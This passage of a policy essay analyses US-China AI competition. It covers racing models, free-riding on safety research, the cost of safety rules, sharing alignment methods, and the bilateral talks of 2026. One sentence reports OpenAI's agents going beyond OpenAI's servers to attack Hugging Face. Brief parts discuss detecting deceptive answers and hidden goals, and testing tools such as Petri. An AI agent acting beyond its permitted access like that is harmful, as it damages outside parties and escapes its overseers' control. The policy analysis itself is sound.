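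The model also suggests that labs might lose some of the benefit of better safety research by racing harder. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. Because they feel safer and speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tested, this faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A safety method that both American and Chinese developers used might similarly encourage both to go faster. The leader's work would then achieve less than the leader hoped, even if the follower paid its share of the research.

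Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint. Their model has two firms and a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. Going above it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can change its speed at any time in response to the other. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can sustain a pattern in which the leader goes a limited distance above the threshold, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, though racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can.

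Because the threshold rises by itself, no firm pays for safety research and none can free-ride on it. The model's assumption about where danger comes from is also important. Only the more capable firm's system can cause a disaster, so a follower does no harm until it takes the lead. The leader in that world would gain nothing from a safer follower, and g would be zero. Other models make different assumptions:

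| Model | What developers choose | Source of safety | Whose systems can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute for performance and for safety | Each developer's own spending | Everyone's, or in one version only the winner's |
| Gan | Compute for capability research | A fixed 5% of compute | Everyone's |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of development | Fixed progress from outside | The most capable developer's |

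None of the three includes a follower that borrows safety work from the leader, so they don't directly support the claim that free-riding makes the leader do less safety research. They do support the claim that close competition can make developers less careful or faster.

### The lead as time for safety

Safety work takes time as well as money, and time matters more when a rival is close. The worked example can include this by subtracting t, the value of the time that each unit of safety work takes:

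s = a + h + b(g − r) − t

If nobody borrows and t is 2, the leader does 4 units of safety work instead of 6, a bigger drop than borrowing caused in any of the earlier cases. A follower that catches up in capability raises t, because the leader then has more to lose from each month's delay.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness*. He warned that the greatest danger would come from a tight race between democracies and authoritarian competitors. Dario Amodei made the idea more specific in a September 2026 essay that called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. He said democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing further would let Chinese projects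 pull ahead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay published four months earlier, argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, private companies in both countries will want to release models faster, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants policymakers to secure a lead of 12–24 months and would profit from one, but its claim about close races is consistent with what Jensen and colleagues found.

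Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep going at the same speed if America slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes this, because Chinese labs learn so much from new American models. A simple formula shows what difference this makes. Let L be the lead in months, d the months by which the leader delays its releases, and f the fraction of that delay that the follower also suffers:

lead remaining = L − d + f × d

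Suppose the lead is seven months and the delay is six. If the follower loses no time, the lead shrinks to one month. If the follower loses half as much time as the leader, the lead shrinks to four months, and if it loses just as much, the lead stays at seven.

This formula compares the models that each side has released. A company that only delays releasing finished models can continue its research, so the gap between what the two sides have internally doesn't shrink and may grow. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that requiring longer tests before release would probably preserve the real American lead. It suggests that if following close behind gains China six months, delaying each American model by another six months might leave the balance about the same.

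This effect is limited. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that Chinese labs gain about seven months in total by learning from American ones. An American delay would therefore slow them by about seven months at most, so the argument holds for a few months of testing but not for a halt of several years.

Slowing the research itself would shrink the lead more. ChinaTalk discusses rules that limit companies' computing power, and points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Giving up a large share of compute therefore loses less ground than one might expect. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, America could give up half its compute and still have about half of a 6.5-month lead. Someone who agrees with Amodei would find that margin uncomfortable, but China would still be behind.

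The lead can also grow. In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Another said that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. Both accounts are anonymous, and the second concerns a complete cut-off that hasn't happened. But if they are right, American companies can gain time for safety work by defending their models against distillation, which gives them another reason to invest in security.

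Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, doubts that a bigger lead would make America more cautious. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that America should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but none of them could say how far ahead would be enough. For a year, tests had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still described China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that the real obstacle to slowing down is anxiety, and that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI development.

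People who worry about America's lead often point to Chinese advantages that Qian considers overstated. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, yet people worry about researchers returning to China. China also generates about twice as much electricity as America, but that can't make up for a lack of advanced chips. Because there is always another such advantage to worry about, good news about the lead doesn't end the worry.

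80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Aschenbrenner had written almost the same thing two years earlier, but he valued the months partly as time for safety work, whereas Sacks was explaining why America had to hurry. If the government agrees with Sacks, preventing Chinese labs from copying American models will lengthen America's lead without producing more safety work.

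Even a comfortable lead over China might not help much, because the leading American companies are also competing with each other. Anthropic can't use a six-month lead over DeepSeek for testing if OpenAI would release an equivalent model next week. In Gan's model, when one of three racing labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A rule that bound every American developer could remove the pressure from domestic competition without China's agreement, up to the limit Amodei describes.

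### What safety rules cost

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules would add about 1% to the cost of training. He starts with the yearly budgets of two non-profits that test AI models, putting METR's at about $5 million and Apollo Research's at about $15 million. He supposes that similar tests would cost a large company $25 million. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People who had worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which gives his 1%.

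He was thinking of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%. A company that could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, that reduction would shorten America's lead by about three days. Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Together, the rules would then double the cost of training and shorten the lead by about three months. But he points out that selling China advanced chips could reduce America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead by at least seven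 and a half months.

Krishnan agrees with most of this but thinks Alexander has measured the wrong thing. He argues that safety staff slow down other people with their reviews and requests, and that speed matters greatly in AI, especially if AI systems start building their successors. He compares safety staff with Facebook's legal department, which had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5%, but he thinks they slow the business down by far more than that. He also worries that the young researchers labs most want to hire will dislike the extra compliance.

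The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Alexander's 1% already accounts for what lab employees said about complexity and delay, although they were only guessing. Krishnan doesn't estimate how much slower Facebook became, and he acknowledges that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. One of his readers, who knows many AI researchers, disputed the point about hiring, saying that most of them wanted to build powerful AI responsibly and that many had moved to Anthropic from other labs.

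Still, Krishnan is right that delay could matter more than money. If a rule required two months of testing before each release and the testing couldn't overlap with other work, the company could lose two months even if the testers cost almost nothing. That would be about 20 times the effect of Alexander's 2%. How much the lead over China shrank would then depend on how much Chinese labs slowed down too.

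Some safety rules might also lengthen the American lead. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased weights, which could make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Krishnan replies that labs already protect their weights carefully because the weights are worth billions, and that theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress.

### What the companies have done

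If Chinese borrowing were discouraging American safety work, the effect might appear in American companies' budgets, but the leading companies don't publish comparable annual figures for safety spending. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because work on making a model follow instructions could count as either safety or product development.

The closest thing to a safety budget was OpenAI's promise in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Trout regards this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks. He also cites reports that leading developers have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should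 have higher priority. None of this points to Chinese borrowing as a cause. OpenAI closed the team eight months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors, and a company that rushes its tests saves time whether or not anyone copies them. The survey covered researchers' opinions about the field's priorities and didn't examine what companies spent or why.

Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is more relevant, because it mentions competitors. The policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not make that pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

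This is evidence that rivalry affects how much a leader is willing to do for safety. Under the new policy, the competitor's capability matters, and the competitor could as easily be OpenAI as a Chinese company. Chinese borrowing could still contribute indirectly. If distillation keeps Chinese models six months behind instead of 13, Anthropic is less likely to have a lead it considers significant, and so less likely to pause. But copying Claude's programming skill would have this effect even if Chinese developers ignored all of Anthropic's safety research.

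Other companies' policies also refer to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It says that some precautions are worth much less if only some developers take them, and that Google's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do something similar.

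These clauses describe something close to a weakest-link good, where a company sees little point in doing much more than the least careful developer. Under them, American companies may do less when other developers have too few safeguards, whereas the free-riding argument predicts that American companies will do less when Chinese developers use their safety work. If a Chinese developer borrowed an American safeguard and used it properly, OpenAI and Google would have more reason to keep to their own requirements.

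## Sharing or withholding safety research

An American company that fears free-riding could keep its safety research secret. But an accident with a Chinese AI system could harm Americans too, which is a reason to share the research.

### The case for giving safety methods away

If a Chinese developer loses control of an AI agent that can break into computer networks, the damage could spread beyond China. OpenAI's agents went beyond OpenAI's own servers when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Americans are therefore better off if Chinese developers have the American methods that would prevent such an accident. The same is true of methods that stop a Chinese model from helping a terrorist grow a pathogen. A company that shares such a method also gains if the danger it avoids outweighs the sales it loses to a better competitor.

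*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, uses this reasoning to propose a government policy on alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The post describes a hypothetical case in which America has discovered a better way to detect deceptive answers or to stop a model's goals from drifting. Classifying the discovery would leave rivals using less safe methods, while publishing it would make them safer too and let America keep its lead in capability. The post compares publishing to giving up one second of lead to move the "doomsday clock" back ten minutes.

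Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that the method halves the chance for whoever uses it.

| | American risk | Chinese risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the method | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| America keeps it secret | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| America publishes it and Chinese developers use it | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

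A safety method kept secret would still reduce the risk of someone losing control, because it would make American systems safer, so the post overstates its case when it says the risk would not change. But in this example, publishing the method roughly doubles the reduction in risk. If Chinese developers ignore the published method, the risk stays at 14.5%, the same as if America had kept it secret. The case for publishing therefore depends on Chinese developers using American work, which is the problem according to the free-riding argument.

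Under the post's proposal, governments would make developers publish their training code, evaluations and red-teaming results, and disclose alignment failures. Outsiders would have to reproduce the results before a developer could deploy its system. An independent authority would decide what counted as an alignment improvement, and international inspectors would check each side, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear programmes. According to the post, government agencies would resist, and democratic institutions would have to compel them. That might work in the United States, but Congress can't compel the Chinese government, so America might have to publish first and hope that China did the same.

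The post quotes Helen Toner, who has argued that if the government restricted publishing, a significant number of researchers would work elsewhere and American innovation would slow.

### Whether safety can be separated from capability

According to the post, publishing alignment methods brings no strategic disadvantage because they don't help anyone win wars or build better products. RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, is an obvious counterexample. The post anticipates this objection and concedes that safety and capability lie on "a spectrum". It says interpretability tools, benchmarks, monitoring systems and red-teaming results add little capability. For methods that improve both safety and capability, it proposes removing the details that bear on capability, or accepting a small loss where that is impossible.

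Removing details makes the work harder to reproduce, even though the post otherwise requires reproducibility. It may also protect less than it seems to, because a capable follower sometimes only needs to know that an idea works.

The claim about war is also doubtful. An army wants a drone or a hacking agent that does what its commander intends, so a method that makes agents more obedient has military value even if it doesn't make them more intelligent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that developers could use advances in safety to make a system more suitable for deployment.

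How much the leader loses by publishing a mixed method depends on how soon the follower would have found it anyway. If Chinese developers would have found it in six months, publication gives them the method and its safety benefits at most six months earlier. Publication makes a more lasting difference for methods that a follower has no commercial reason to look for, such as ways to detect hidden goals in a model. But the follower also has little commercial reason to use these methods. A leader that wanted Chinese developers to adopt one might have to release working software with the paper so that they could try it with almost no effort.

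### The nuclear precedent

America faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw clear benefits in preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviet Union did put locks on its own weapons, though it is hard to say how much American advice contributed.

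Later American governments were less willing to share the locks. They refused to give them to China in the 1990s and to Pakistan after 2001, though they gave Pakistan other equipment and training for guarding its nuclear weapons. By then American designers had built the locks deep into the warhead, so a useful explanation of them would have revealed much more about the weapon.

America did more to protect nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American weapons scientists spent years helping Russian institutes install barriers, detectors and accounting systems for plutonium and enriched uranium. The American government paid for much of the work because it feared that thieves would sell the material to terrorists or hostile states.

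America cooperated with China on civil nuclear safety and security. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that this cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and "eager to learn", while America led in every part of the field. The two countries' weapons laboratories began their own exchanges in the 1990s. These stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

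In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that American decisions of this kind depend on the technology as well as the politics. A government can explain a simple device in general terms, even to an enemy. Sharing a complex system requires long contact and a good deal of trust between experts from both countries, who may give away secrets in the process. This would help explain why America could tell the Soviet Union about simple locks at the height of the Cold War, but worked closely with Russian institutes only after relations improved.

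Many AI safety methods are easy to transfer because a Chinese developer can download a paper or a testing program without anyone from the two countries meeting. The unwritten skill of investigating a misbehaving model is harder to pass on, and American companies that accuse Chinese companies of theft are unlikely to invite those companies' engineers to learn it.

The comparison with nuclear locks fails in several other ways. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF made language models much more useful. The American government controlled both the locks and the decision to share them, but AI safety methods mostly belong to companies that compete with the likely recipients. A government also wants locks for itself because they stop its officers from using a weapon without orders, but a safeguard may annoy an AI developer's customers and raise its costs.

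Engineers could also test whether a lock worked, but nobody knows whether today's alignment methods will control much more capable systems. Publishing these methods might therefore give a follower false confidence. America could describe its locks to one government, but a published AI method is available to every government and company, including those America would rather not help.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

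A method that trains a model not to explain how to make nerve agents can also train it not to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". They describe three ways in which a developer can suppress a subject:

- Remove it from the training data. This usually means training a new model at great expense, but the model then lacks the information unless someone supplies it later.
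- Train the finished model to avoid it. This costs less and the change persists, though users may find ways round it.
- Add hidden instructions or filters to the service. This is cheap and easy to change, but doesn't alter the model itself.

Methods that use written principles are particularly flexible, because to adapt them a developer only has to rewrite the principles and retrain the model. Ball and Hackemann's examples are Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

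China's internet regulator has reportedly required developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also discuss Elon Musk's changes to Grok, his company's model, and the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies, so they don't treat this as a purely Chinese problem.

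The Chinese examples also show that withholding new papers would achieve little now, because Chinese developers already have the methods they need for censorship. Ball and Hackemann think alignment research prevents serious harm, so they don't want it to stop. They call for better auditing, competition between different models, public education and more thought from researchers about misuse.

Their concern is more convincing when applied to research that makes refusals harder to bypass. Refusals that no prompt or further training could undo might keep a terrorist from getting a recipe for a pathogen, but they could also keep a Chinese student from learning about Tiananmen.

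### Which work rivals can share most safely

Sharing test results carries a different risk. A rival who reads that a model can help a novice make a pathogen learns that the capability exists, and perhaps which questions bring it out. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve national security information that could leak to a partner. Estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may also require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

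Developers can reduce this risk by sharing the testing software and keeping the dangerous questions and results private. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a general testing framework called Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues think probably exposes no sensitive details about national infrastructure. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what partners could learn about each other. It let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of an agreed resolution.

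Bucknall and colleagues come mostly from Western universities and policy institutes. They assess four areas of technical safety work by asking whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm. They divide the areas into two groups.

| Area | Example | Main concern | How hard cooperation would be |
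|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner could build in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | Countries could shape the rules to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or research software | A partner could use it to build more capable or harmful systems | More challenging |
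| Evaluations | Tests for help with biological weapons | The work could reveal national security information | More challenging |

These are judgments based on the features of each kind of work, and Bucknall and colleagues don't think governments should avoid the harder areas altogether. They also didn't try to compare the benefits. That omission matters for protocols, which are low-risk largely because they contain what all the parties already know. For the same reason, protocols give a follower little new research to free-ride on.

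Verification could be more valuable, because if America and China could each confirm how much computing power the other was using, they could agree to slow down without relying on each other's word. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by developing the verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also see room for common standards on protecting model weights, as long as each company keeps the details of its own defences confidential.

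### What American companies publish and withhold

American companies already follow something like the policy of keeping capabilities research private and making alignment research public. They have published methods such as Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, along with their safety policies and system cards.

Some of them also release working tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that has one AI model test another in simulated conversations and flags worrying behavior. Later that month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the user writes. A Chinese developer can use either for free, and could give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy against nerve agents or against criticism of the Party.

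The companies withhold most of what would help a rival build a better model, including their training data, the details of their largest training runs and their models' full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes outside safety research harder. The companies withhold some safety and security work too, such as unpatched software flaws, the most dangerous test questions and the details of how they guard their model weights. Publishing these could help attackers.

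Other information goes only to selected companies. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If one of them discovers a jailbreak that works on many models, its American rivals may hear about it long before Alibaba does, even if Alibaba's models have the same weakness. But members now also use the forum to share information about suspected distillation, which would be hard to do if the suspected companies belonged to it.

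Governments also cooperate on AI safety testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its founding members included America, Britain and several other countries, but not China.

University researchers are less divided by nationality. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, and has remained so. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

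### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration held its own talks with Beijing in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these the two countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting Geneva.

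At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the talks in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese foreign ministry calls them the China-US AI Dialogue.

The incident channel could be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu says much depends on how the agreement defines an "incident" and who answers the channel on each side.

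In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, though explaining how to run a test reveals less than sharing the results.

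Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention exchanging testing practices. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

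Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent announced a more specific agreement that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the new commitment appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.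 None of these reports says that the two countries have begun exchanging testing practices.

The talks have not eased the dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying that America must take concrete steps to address the problems it has created. Bessent sees no conflict between cooperating on military safeguards and competing in technology. According to TechRadar, he argues that American labs must preserve their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

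Washington is offering to discuss testing while trying to hold back Chinese capabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
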